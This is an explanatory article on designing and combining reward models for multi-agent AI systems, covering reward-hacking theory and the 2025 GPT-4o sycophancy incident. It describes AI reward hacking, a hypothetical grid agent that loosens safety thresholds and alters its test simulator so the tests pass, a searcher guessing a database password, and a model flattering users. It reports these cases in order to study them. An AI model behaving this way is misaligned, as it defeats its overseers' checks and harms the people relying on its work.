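# Reward models for large AI systems with many interacting components

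## Reward models and the ways an AI system grows

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an output of an AI system, such as an answer or a report, and returns a score predicting how much people or other judges would like it compared with the alternatives. Developers then train the AI system to produce outputs that score higher. The method became standard with chatbots, in which one language model takes one prompt and produces one reply. Many newer systems are compound systems, in which several components, such as language models in different roles, search tools and checking programs, pass outputs to one another until a task is complete. The reward model then has to score the joint work of many components, sometimes over hours, which makes it harder to decide what the score should measure and to check that it still measures it.

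A reward model's score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each and shifts towards those with higher rewards. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that receives 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Nobody can write a rule like that for a good research report. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. But people can often say which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write the ideal one, and reward models start from such comparisons.

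### From comparisons to scores

Reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a human rater preferred. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the rater preferred this second answer. The record contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's reason, which may have been the correct name, the longer answer or the polite caveat. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose training method became the template for later work, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

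To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score *r* and predicts the chance that a judge prefers output A to output B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose report A has a score of 2 and report B a score of 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95% for the higher-scoring report.

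Training fits the unknown scores to the raters' known choices. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. The model is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer, which predicted the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. According to Lambert, developers mostly go through the data only once because further passes risk overfitting.

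Two properties of these scores matter a good deal once a system grows. First, only the difference between scores counts, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data don't determine how a score on one question relates to a score on another. Second, the size of the difference reflects how predictably raters choose, not how much better one output is. If 95% of raters reject a report because its title has a spelling mistake, the fitted gap is about 3. If a false figure ruins the report but only one rater in four notices it, and the rest choose at random, the sound report wins 62.5% of the time and the gap is about 0.5.

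### Training and selection against a score

A component's policy is the rule that determines its output, usually the weights of a language model. Training normally begins with a policy that has already learned to imitate good answers. The policy generates an output for a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. These steps then repeat with the updated policy. If a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum, that program, called a verifier, can supply the reward instead of a learned model.

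According to Lambert, the standard version of this loop simplifies ordinary reinforcement learning. Each episode consists of one prompt and one completion, the completion does not affect the next prompt, and a single score covers the entire text. These simplifications matter little for a chatbot that answers one question, but they no longer hold in a compound system, where one component's output becomes another's input.

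A score alone also doesn't show whether the policy did well for that particular prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular remedy introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares several outputs for the same prompt. For example, four answers with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 have an average of 0.425. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.19, gives +1.4, −0.7, +0.4 and −1.2. The optimiser makes the first and third answers more likely and the other two less likely, applying the same number to every word of an answer. If all four scores were equal, the policy would learn nothing from the group.

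Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without training the system. The system generates N outputs, scores them all with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. From the four answers above, it would return the one that scored 0.7. This takes extra compute on every use.

Both training and selection move a system's outputs away from those of the model it started with. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far:

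$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here *Q* is the starting model's distribution over outputs and *P* is the new model's. If the starting model chose evenly between two answers and the new model picks the first 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Real models have too many possible outputs to sum over, so developers sample outputs from the new model and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus a constant β times the KL divergence. A KL budget is a limit on that divergence. Developers impose one because the learned score is only a proxy for quality, and beyond some point outputs get worse as the score rises, which is called over-optimisation.

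### A research system with one score

The example from here on is a small compound system that writes research reports and has eight components. A planner splits the user's question into five narrower ones and gives each to a separate searcher. The planner is the system's orchestrator because it decides which other components run and what they work on. A writer turns the searchers' notes into a draft report, and a checker compares the draft with the notes and removes unsupported claims. A judge then scores the final report, and this score is the global reward. Separate scores for the plan, the notes or the draft would be local rewards, but this system has none.

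Suppose the system is asked how bus use in a city changed after a fare cut. The third searcher copies a passenger count from an outdated table. The writer builds the main finding on that count, and the checker passes the report because it matches the notes. The judge, who knows the true count, gives the report a score of 1, when a sound report would have earned 2. *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for tuning compound systems, describes the same kind of cascade, in which a language model misreads a query, the search returns irrelevant material, and later tools work on wrong inputs.

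Group comparison does not by itself show which component was at fault. Four runs of the system yield four scores, and in a run that scored below average, all eight components receive the same negative number, including four searchers whose notes were accurate. Working out what each component contributed is called credit assignment. The pairwise loss can still help. Wu and colleagues use it to fit a separate reward for each component, but each of their pairs consists of two outputs from one component, and to label a pair they have to find out which output leads to the better final result.

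### Five kinds of growth

People call a system large for several unrelated reasons. Each of them strains a different step in building the reward.

The most visible way a system grows is in its number of components, which makes the reward difficult to divide. With fifty searchers instead of five, one score has to guide fifty-three components. There are also more choices of what to reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes eight units to which a reward can attach, from a single token (a word or part of one) to the whole team.

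Longer runs make it difficult to measure what any one step contributed, even when there is only one component. *Kimi K2.6*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's announcement of its model of that name, describes a run of over 12 hours and more than 4,000 tool calls in which the model rewrote the software that runs a small language model on a Mac. The final speed is a single number that follows thousands of decisions. Repeating the run could help show which decisions mattered, but eight such runs would take about 96 hours of execution in total and yield only eight scores.

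Adding objectives makes it harder to produce a single score. The owner of the research system may want reports that are accurate, complete and readable, with a low cost per report and no private data. If a developer trained one reward model for each quality and added the scores, the sum would give more weight to the qualities that raters spot most reliably, because the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores reflects how consistently raters agree. Readability, for example, is easier to spot than a missing source.

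With more raters, the difficulty is learning the preferences at all. More data will average out the noise in one person's inconsistent choices, but it won't resolve disagreement between people. If six raters in ten always want a short report and four always want a long one with full references, the formula fits a gap of 0.4 in favour of the short report. That gap represents a mild preference that none of the ten holds, and a policy trained on it will write short reports for everyone.

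Finally, the work may become harder to assess. In another of Moonshot AI's examples, K2.6 produced a 40-page, 7,000-word astrophysics paper with a dataset of more than 20,000 entries. Someone who has an hour to compare two such papers will read the summaries, look at the charts and pick the one that seems more careful, and the reward model will learn to predict that choice.

### How large present systems are

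The published figures mainly cover the first two kinds of growth. Moonshot AI gives figures for its Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator splits a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. The largest figure comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which reports how a group of agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, after a smaller group had settled a related question about the Euler equations. For comparison, *s$^3$* (2026) is an open experiment in training teams of small language models by reinforcement learning.

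| System | Source | Agents together | Length or volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | Moonshot AI | up to 100 | 1,500 coordinated steps |
| Kimi K2.6 Agent Swarm | Moonshot AI | up to 300 | 4,000 coordinated steps |
| Euler run | OpenAI | nearly 100 | about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes run | OpenAI | about 10,000 | 88 hours, 2.7 million messages, about 130 billion output tokens |
| Trained teams of small models | *s$^3$* | 4 | up to 9,216 tokens per agent in one of two tasks |

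Moonshot AI has since moved the product to a newer model, Kimi K3, but its *Agent Swarm* page still lists a maximum of 300 sub-agents, with over 4,000 tool calls per task. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were part of an internal research effort, so that figure is not a product limit like Moonshot AI's.

These figures also don't show that anyone trained a system of that size against a reward. Zhang treats Moonshot AI's numbers as a description of what the company deploys, not as a training run that outsiders have reproduced. Kimi is still the clearest public case in Zhang's survey of orchestration learned through reinforcement learning. For the coding products Codex, from OpenAI, and Claude Code, from Anthropic, Zhang found public accounts of agents working in parallel but no disclosure of whether the companies train the coordination itself. Since that survey, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said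 that the company's models now sometimes train in environments with other agents and tools for messaging them, according to *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI.

A high agent count is also weak evidence that the extra agents helped. Brown had no evidence that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not compared the two because of the cost. Understanding AI also cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5, where going from one agent to ten produced the largest gain.

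The Navier–Stokes run was large, but in some ways it was an easy case for reward design. It had one objective, no raters with conflicting tastes, and a result that a computer could verify after 17 hours of further work to put the proof into a checkable form. The eight-component research system has none of these advantages. The small scale of the experiments does limit what they can show. The teams in *s$^3$* have four members, each a model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, and Zhang finds a general gap between the scale that companies report and the scale at which open researchers test their methods.

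## Stating what the whole system should achieve

The owner of the research system has to state what a good report is before anyone can train the system or judge its reports. Writing a brief for each component may not be enough, because the system's goal isn't necessarily the sum of those briefs. A searcher's brief, for example, would be to return accurate figures with their sources, and the checker's would be to remove whatever the notes don't support.

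Suppose all eight components follow their briefs on the question about bus use. One searcher finds 12 million boardings for the year before the fare cut, and another finds 10 million journeys for the year after it. Both figures are correct, but someone who changes buses once makes two boardings and only one journey. The writer reports a fall of 17%, and the checker accepts this because both figures appear in the notes. If the average journey takes 1.3 boardings, 10 million journeys are 13 million boardings, and bus use rose by about 8%.

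The error lies in how two sets of notes fit together, which none of the briefs covers. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of components, because *n* components form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The eight components in the research system form 28 pairs, and 50 would form 1,225. Two components can cause a failure together even if they never exchange anything directly. In the research system, 16 of the 28 pairs exchange something directly, but the two searchers don't, so testing each handover on its own would have found nothing wrong.

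*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which examines where autonomous AI systems need human judgment, concludes that checks on components can't replace checks on the system, because interacting controllers can cause accidents even when every component works as designed. A similar problem arises in training, where developers cannot directly convert people's preferences about a final result into preferences about each component's output, according to *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025), which presents a training method for compound systems.

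The owner therefore has to describe the final result. For the research system, the global reward could be high when a reader who relies on the report reaches the same conclusions as someone who has checked every source. The bus report fails by that standard, whichever component one blames. Applying the standard to thousands of reports would take too much work, so the judge's score will be a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the true quality, which is called the gold reward.

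### How multi-agent systems fail in practice

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied logs of systems in which several language models work together. Experts read 150 of these logs and identified 14 kinds of failure. Their agreement when labeling the failures reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 logs from seven frameworks. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the framework.

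The 14 kinds fall into three categories, which the bus example can illustrate.

| Category | Share of failures | How it could appear in the research system |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | The planner's instructions leave open which measure of bus use to look for |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | A searcher's source explains that the figure counts journeys, but the notes omit this |
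| Task verification | 23.5% | The checker confirms that both figures are in the notes, but not that they are comparable |

All three rows describe the same wrong report, so the shares are a poor guide to which component to blame. They are better evidence of how often a failure involves the arrangement of the system. Cemri and colleagues also tested this by changing the arrangement. In one framework, better instructions raised the share of completed programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%, and a new structure for the agents' work raised it to 40.6%. With either change, most tasks still failed. In another case, a system wrote a chess program that passed its own checks but didn't work properly, because the checks left out some of what a player would expect of a chess game.

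The failure rates in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which are now well out of date, but the types of failure it lists have lasted longer. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still finds that poor workflow design, wrong execution order and weak coordination are major causes of system failure, and urges researchers to work on these instead of individual agents' reasoning. The list of 14 types is also incomplete. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that work for different people and keep private information can fail in other ways, and a reward for such a team has to cover those failures too.

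### Objectives that leave something out

Even a careful description of the final result will omit something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to business contracts, which never cover every situation, and argues that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem, not merely a result of poor engineering. The owner of the research system might list accuracy, completeness, readability, cost and privacy, but forget to say that the searchers shouldn't overload a small charity's website.

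Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission does serious harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and a machine maximises a proxy reward that includes only some of them. In their example, the designer of a content recommendation service values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100.

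Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses up the limit exactly and gives a total of 16. The designer puts only revenue and engagement into the proxy because they are easier to measure. As the machine raises these two at the expense of the others, the total rises at first, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. But the proxy doesn't peak until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at 0. By then the total has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

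The loss stops there because the resource limit uses squared values, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general theorem about worlds where lowering an attribute always frees resources for something else. In these worlds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually drives the total below any given level. The proof assumes that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns help to ensure. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low, and that the machine keeps going until the proxy can rise no further.

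The research system meets some of these conditions. With a fixed number of tool calls, searching for more sources leaves fewer calls for checking them. Some omitted attributes can only get so bad, since a report can't be less than completely unreadable, but one leak of private data could do more harm than all the good reports do good. Ordinary training doesn't meet the last condition, since developers stop after a limited number of steps and usually penalise distance from the starting model. The theorem gives good reason to expect a peak followed by a decline if training goes on long enough, but it doesn't prove that every incomplete reward will lead to disaster.

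### How rarely a proxy is safe to raise

A proxy reward can include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy can never lower the gold reward. They call two rewards hackable if the rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. More loosely, reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the intended task.

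In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2 together. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and omits only the kitchen, it is still incomplete but not hackable, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that the owner values more.

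The proxy reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic 60% of the time and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy gets the higher proxy reward (0.6 versus 0.5) but the lower gold reward (0.6 versus 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the gold reward. If a system can vary its action probabilities continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the gold reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces for the two rewards are parallel, they cross, and some small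 change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness.

With a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the gold reward, provided the policies' action frequencies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that condition as a small correction and extends the impossibility result to inaccurate simulators. If a developer trains the research system on a saved copy of the web, even a perfect reward can favour a policy that does worse on the live web. In that case, a finite list of policies no longer guarantees a safe alternative.

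A language model picks each word from a set of probabilities that training shifts gradually, so real training comes close to the condition of continuous variation. The weak point is the definition of hackability, which Skalse and colleagues themselves call arguably too strict. A single reversal makes a pair hackable, even if the loss is tiny or training would never come across the policies involved. The more practical question for the owner of the research system is whether training will make the reports worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) comes close to this question by defining a reasonable proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less gold reward than a chosen reference policy. The starting model would be the natural reference.

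### Very capable systems and fixed objectives

A hackable proxy may do very little harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) looked for conditions under which the harm is catastrophic. They consider a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and a system capable enough to find the best way of achieving it. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that made random changes would do little damage because it could hardly write code that anyone would accept.

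To separate catastrophe from mere disappointment, they compare two values. One is the best that a system could be expected to achieve with no information about its surroundings or about what people want, which is useless but harmless. The other is what people would get if a highly capable system maximised an objective unrelated to their preferences, and this is typically far worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold *V*† between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must carry about the gold reward to stay above the threshold:

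$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\;D_{KL}\big(V^\dagger\,\|\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy $\hat r$ contains about the gold reward $r^*$. On the right, *p* is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome if it tried. The KL divergence compares two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities *V*† and ε, where ε is the value under an unrelated objective plus half its standard deviation. The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know beforehand which outcomes the system will be able to reach. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the proxy must in effect pick out about a million safe outcomes to make sure the system can reach one.

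With *V*† at 0.5, ε at 0.001 and *p* at one in a million, the divergence is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits. A rater's choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so meeting the bound with comparisons alone would take at least 4 million of them. That is far more than InstructGPT's training used, but 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, and a large company could collect that much.

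Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive totals by assuming that each outcome in the coding example takes terabytes to specify and that the proxy must cover millions or billions of outcomes. For the divergence alone to reach a terabyte, with *V*† still at 0.5, ε would have to be roughly 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, which would make safe outcomes almost unimaginably rare. If safe outcomes are common, picking one out takes far fewer bits than describing it in full, which may well take terabytes.

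The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of another. Reward models are useful only because this assumption is false. For example, a rater who likes a report will probably like the same report with one sentence changed. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound can stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Their argument is plausible when the outcomes are near-copies, but less so when they are linked only by a broad lesson, such as that people dislike blackouts.

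A third assumption is that the proxy contains no information about the environment beyond what the gold reward implies. A reward model built on a pretrained language model doesn't fit this assumption well, since its training text describes how the world works as well as what people want. The theorem is a serious reason not to give a fixed outcome score to a system that can optimise it without limit, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of how much preference data the research system needs.

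In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy replace the harmless reference value with a simpler baseline, the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this baseline, but nobody would call that a catastrophe, so they measure how far performance falls from the baseline towards the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the baseline is 10 and the unrelated course is worth 0, a system that achieves 9.9 has undone 1% of the existing benefits, and one that achieves 2 has undone 80%. A designer can use the baseline without the theory. The owner of the research system would ask what readers would know about bus use without the report, and a confident false finding would leave them worse off than no report.

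### Choosing what to score

A designer can score outcomes, score the actions that lead to them, revise the objective as failures appear, or limit how well the system can pursue the objective. A designer can also combine these approaches, each of which has a different weakness.

The great advantage of scoring outcomes is that the designer doesn't need to know how to achieve them. Marklund and colleagues give the example of rewarding a system for curing cancer. An outcome score can also catch errors that arise between components, such as the mismatched bus figures. But the score doesn't depend on the method used. If the judge sees only the final report, a searcher that gets a figure by guessing the password to a bus company's database scores as high as one that finds it in a public document.

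A score for actions can penalise the guessed password directly, and one way to use such a score is to train a system to imitate human work. With action scores, however, the system learns only what the designer already recognises as good practice. Action scores are also proxies. If searchers earn credit for giving two sources for every figure, they can cite two web pages that copied it from the same table. Marklund and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to action scores, but Skalse and colleagues' theorem does, because it covers rewards for actions as well as situations.

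For the research system, it makes sense to base the global reward on the final report and to use rules about actions mainly as prohibitions. For instance, the searchers may not enter private databases, and no component may alter the checker. Where possible, the developer should enforce these rules by withholding access, since the system can trade off a penalty against other scores. Withholding access limits the available policies, which is one of two ways to prevent hacking that Skalse and colleagues identify. The other is to limit optimisation.

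Revising the objective has some theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculate each attribute's sensitivity, the value gained per unit of resources spent on it. At the start of the recommendation example, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the two attributes in the proxy are the right ones to raise. They prove that raising the most sensitive attributes increases the total value close to the current state. But as all four values approach 5, the sensitivities converge on 0.1 and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer then has to stop the machine or give it a new objective.

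This guarantee has two further conditions. First, the machine must not waste resources, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. Without this condition, the best plan that is safe in every case is to switch the machine off immediately and gain nothing. Second, the machine must change the world slowly relative to how often the designer steps in, which is hard to meet in long runs. In a 12-hour run like Moonshot AI's, a designer who reviewed the objective once a day would see only the finished result.

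Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a machine that leaves unchanged every attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. But nobody has a complete list of these attributes. If a machine could keep them all constant, and the designer regularly updated the proxy by choosing the most and least sensitive attributes each time, the process would converge on the best possible state.

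Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually fix a particular failure once someone has found it, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They see promise in continually updating the objective while the system works, using feedback from people and questions about outcomes the system is unsure of. They leave open when this would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

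Their other main proposal is to limit capability, which can make the system useful as well as prevent harm. They prove that, however little information a proxy can carry, some choice of proxy and optimisation strength will do better than the harmless but useless policy. The only other requirement is that the policies that look equally good without information are not all equally good. They call the result Goldilocks' Law because too much optimisation is catastrophic and the right amount is valuable. Their proof limits optimisation with a KL penalty like the one in ordinary training, but measured from the uninformed policies.

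The proof shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, but it doesn't identify either one or show how large the gain will be. Finding the right limit for a reward learned from limited preference data takes experiments. The research system has a better starting point than the proof assumes, because a pretrained model can already write a passable report. A tight limit would keep the system close to that starting point, but it would also rule out any better methods that differ too much from it.

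Developers often stop training early and then deploy the model with fixed weights, so it no longer explicitly maximises any reward. Marklund and colleagues leave to future work whether the model might still act as though it were maximising one, and under what conditions it would be safe.

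## Combining several reward signals into one score

Of the research system's five objectives, a program can measure cost, a verifier can search for private data, and reward models can score accuracy, completeness and readability. But the optimiser needs one number per report, and designers usually produce it with a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each *r* is the score from one signal, and the designer chooses each weight *w* to express how much that quality matters.

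### What a weighted sum hides

Training responds to differences between outputs for the same prompt, so a signal's influence is its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores. Suppose the readability scores for a group of reports have a standard deviation of 2 and the accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. With equal weights, readability has four times the influence of accuracy and, if the two vary independently, accounts for 94% of the variance in the total (4 out of 4.25). To give them equal influence, the designer would have to weight accuracy four times as heavily as readability.

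The spread also changes from prompt to prompt and over the course of training. If all four reports on a question contain the right figures, accuracy has no effect on what the policy learns from that question, however large its weight. Similarly, a signal that the policy almost always satisfies has little effect on training, and the other signals determine most of what the policy learns. The weights that a designer tuned in the first week may therefore produce quite different priorities by the third.

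Adding a signal dilutes the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's total scores, and each independent signal increases that standard deviation. If *n* independent signals contribute equally to the variance of the total, the correlation between any one of them and the total is 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two signals and 0.45 for five. All the signals also share one KL budget, so moving the policy towards one quality leaves less room to move it towards another.

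Different combinations of scores can give the same total. An accurate but unreadable report might score 1 + 0 and a readable but false one 0 + 1, and the optimiser would treat them as equally good. A large gain on one signal can also offset a failure on another. If leaking private data loses 3 points and a vivid story about a named bus passenger gains 4, the policy will learn to tell the story even though it leaks private data.

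### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. For each update, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one model.

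OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

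Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.15 in favour of flattery. The frank answer still wins after any one or two of these changes, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.05, and every training step makes flattery more likely. Someone who tested each change alone would have seen only a small shift in the scores each time, with the frank answer still ahead.

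OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The offline tests, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. That test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns, all of which flattery can improve. The new reward also came from thumbs ratings, so the A/B test shared its main flaw and was a poor check on it.

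Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to test, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results from users and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the problems with the model's behavior were clear, so late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation). On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

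OpenAI's account gives no weights and no results from training runs that left out one change at a time, so it doesn't establish how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. The case is still good evidence that testing each change separately, like testing each component separately, isn't enough. Before adding a signal, a designer can at least rescore answers that the old reward correctly rejected and check that the new total still rejects them.

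### Normalising each reward separately

The unequal spreads have a fairly simple remedy, which is to rescale each signal before adding it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, do this within each group of outputs for the same prompt. Where GRPO adds the rewards and then normalises the total, their method normalises each reward and then adds the results:

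$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A = w_1 A_1 + \dots + w_n A_n$$

The means and standard deviations come from the group, and *A* is the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an output. A final step normalises *A* across the whole batch of prompts so it doesn't grow with the number of rewards. When the NVIDIA team left out this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

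The method also preserves some distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose the system writes two reports, and each gets a 1 or 0 from an accuracy check and a 1 or 0 from a readability check. If the first report passes both checks and the second passes neither, their totals are 2 and 0. If the first passes only one check and the second still passes neither, the totals are 1 and 0. GRPO turns both pairs of totals into +1 and −1. Normalising each check separately gives +2 and −2 in the first case and +1 and −1 in the second, before the batch step.

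Normalising each reward separately doesn't break every tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and write that their method yields non-zero advantages where GRPO yields none. Each reward has non-zero normalised scores on its own, but the second reward is one minus the first, so with equal weights the scores cancel and the sum is zero for all three outputs. The owner has to decide whether an accurate but unreadable report is better than a readable but false one, and express that preference through unequal weights or some other rule.

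Normalisation also gives rare events more influence. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it receives a normalised score of about 3.9 for correctness, whereas each correct answer receives 1 if half the group is correct. This helps when success is rare because the task is hard, but it does harm when the differences are noise. If four reports differ in cost by a fraction of a cent, normalisation stretches those differences to the same size as the gap between a true finding and a false one. A designer can avoid this by rounding the scores before normalising them, so that trivial differences become zero.

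In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, separate normalisation gave an average accuracy of 32.8% and the correct format in 80.7% of outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was either 0 or 1, so part of the gain may have come from putting them on a common scale.

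Summing rewards can fail badly when nothing corrects their scales. In the same experiment, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation produced the correct format in 0% of outputs. A likely reason is that ordinary GRPO enlarges differences in the format reward when all the calls in a group are equally correct, while this version leaves them small.

Separate normalisation doesn't prevent dilution, because the final batch step still divides by the spread of the total. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write code with rewards for passing tests and for keeping answers short, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With their method, the third reward made errors rarer on all four benchmarks but also lowered the share of tests passed on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. But with ordinary GRPO, it raised that share on three of them. An extra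 signal can help the main objective when it rewards a step towards that objective, as code has to run before it can pass a test.

Other groups have since adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) uses it for a system that improves prompts for image generators. The same problem of unequal spreads also arises between agents, and designers need to handle it separately when they divide credit among components.

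### Gates and hard constraints

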